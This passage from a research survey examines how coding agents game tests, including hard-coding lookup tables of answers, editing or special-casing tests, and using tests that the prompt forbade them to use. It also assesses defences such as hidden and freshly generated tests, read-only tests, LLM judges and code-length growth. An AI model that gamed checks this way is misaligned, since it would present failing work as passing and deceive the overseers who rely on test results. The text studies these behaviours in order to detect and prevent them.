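Language models have also had trouble finding short programs when asked for them directly. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models to write the shortest program that prints a given sequence. In their example, a 320-bit program prints a sequence of 592 bits (74 bytes). A hard-coded list of numbers with no evident pattern takes up 181 of the program's bits, while three regular runs, one of which begins 110, 113, 116, take only 69 bits together. On real text, audio and DNA, GPT-4o's programs printed the wrong sequence or failed about 40% of the time, and Llama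 3.1 405B's did so 78% of the time. Some programs were too simple to reproduce the sequence, while others repeated the input in a complicated way. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better.

*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) suggests rewarding agents during training for compressing collections of programs into shared libraries, but warns that code that compresses well may not be easier to reuse.

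### More tests, hidden tests and review

Adding visible tests has an uncertain effect. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. Extra tests also do little to discourage a lookup table under a pass-or-fail reward, because an agent can write a script that adds the new answers to the table.

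Testing on new inputs exposes a table of memorised answers, whatever its length. A program that is wrong on 10% of cases has only a 12% chance of passing 20 independent new tests, and such a table has almost no chance. *X-Coder* (2026) describes 700 attempts at contest problems by a model trained with reinforcement learning. In 56 of them the model hard-coded sample answers, and in four more it returned a constant or a similar guess. All but one of these 60 programs failed every hidden test. The exception also contained a correct general algorithm. A length penalty would have been useful there, because the hard-coded lines were unnecessary.

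Hidden tests lose their value if an agent can obtain them or if someone repeatedly uses the test results to select programs. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) therefore generates inputs for its optimisation tasks at grading time, and checks correctness on different inputs from those it uses to measure speed. Where official tests are public, it adds modified versions with new expected outputs. Zarov and colleagues likewise consider freshly generated programs the complete fix for lookup tables. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) recommends re-scoring programs on private tests, after finding that two of four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the optimisation problems it examined.

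In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding every test reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved more of the agents' performance and stopped them from editing the tests, though they could still special-case them. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) compared five models on 148 difficult tasks. The models solved 15.5–24.4% at the first attempt without tests and 37.2–54.7% with all the tests in the prompt, including in trials where the prompt forbade them to use the tests. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since tests can settle details that a short specification leaves open.

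A reviewer can identify hard-coded answers even in a program that passes every test. Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with language models acting as judges. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code also passed the held-out tests. On the clearly stated problems, GPT-5 as a judge missed no known case of hard-coding or test-editing and wrongly flagged one submission. Whenever it judged a submission honest despite a failed held-out test, it was right. The held-out tests therefore added very little to the judge's verdicts. However, the comparison included only 12 true cases, and people checked only some of the submissions that no method had flagged.

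Judges detect less of the cheating in larger programs. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, they detected 86–89% of cheating on contest problems but 42–65% on the software tasks. SpecBench's programs are many thousands of lines long, which makes them even harder to review.

Code length can be measured without writing new tests or reading the code, but a single measurement is little help below the crossover, where a table of answers is still shorter than a general program. Measuring how length grows with the number of tests could be more informative. If an agent rebuilt the C compiler with twice as many visible tests, a table would need roughly another 2,900 lines, while a general compiler should grow only where the new tests exposed missing features. Occam algorithms are defined by this condition, since their hypotheses must grow more slowly than the number of cases. Memorising networks similarly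 needed larger weights as their training sets grew. The check would have to count data files as well as code, and it would miss programs that return a constant answer or delegate the work, because these stay short however many tests there are.
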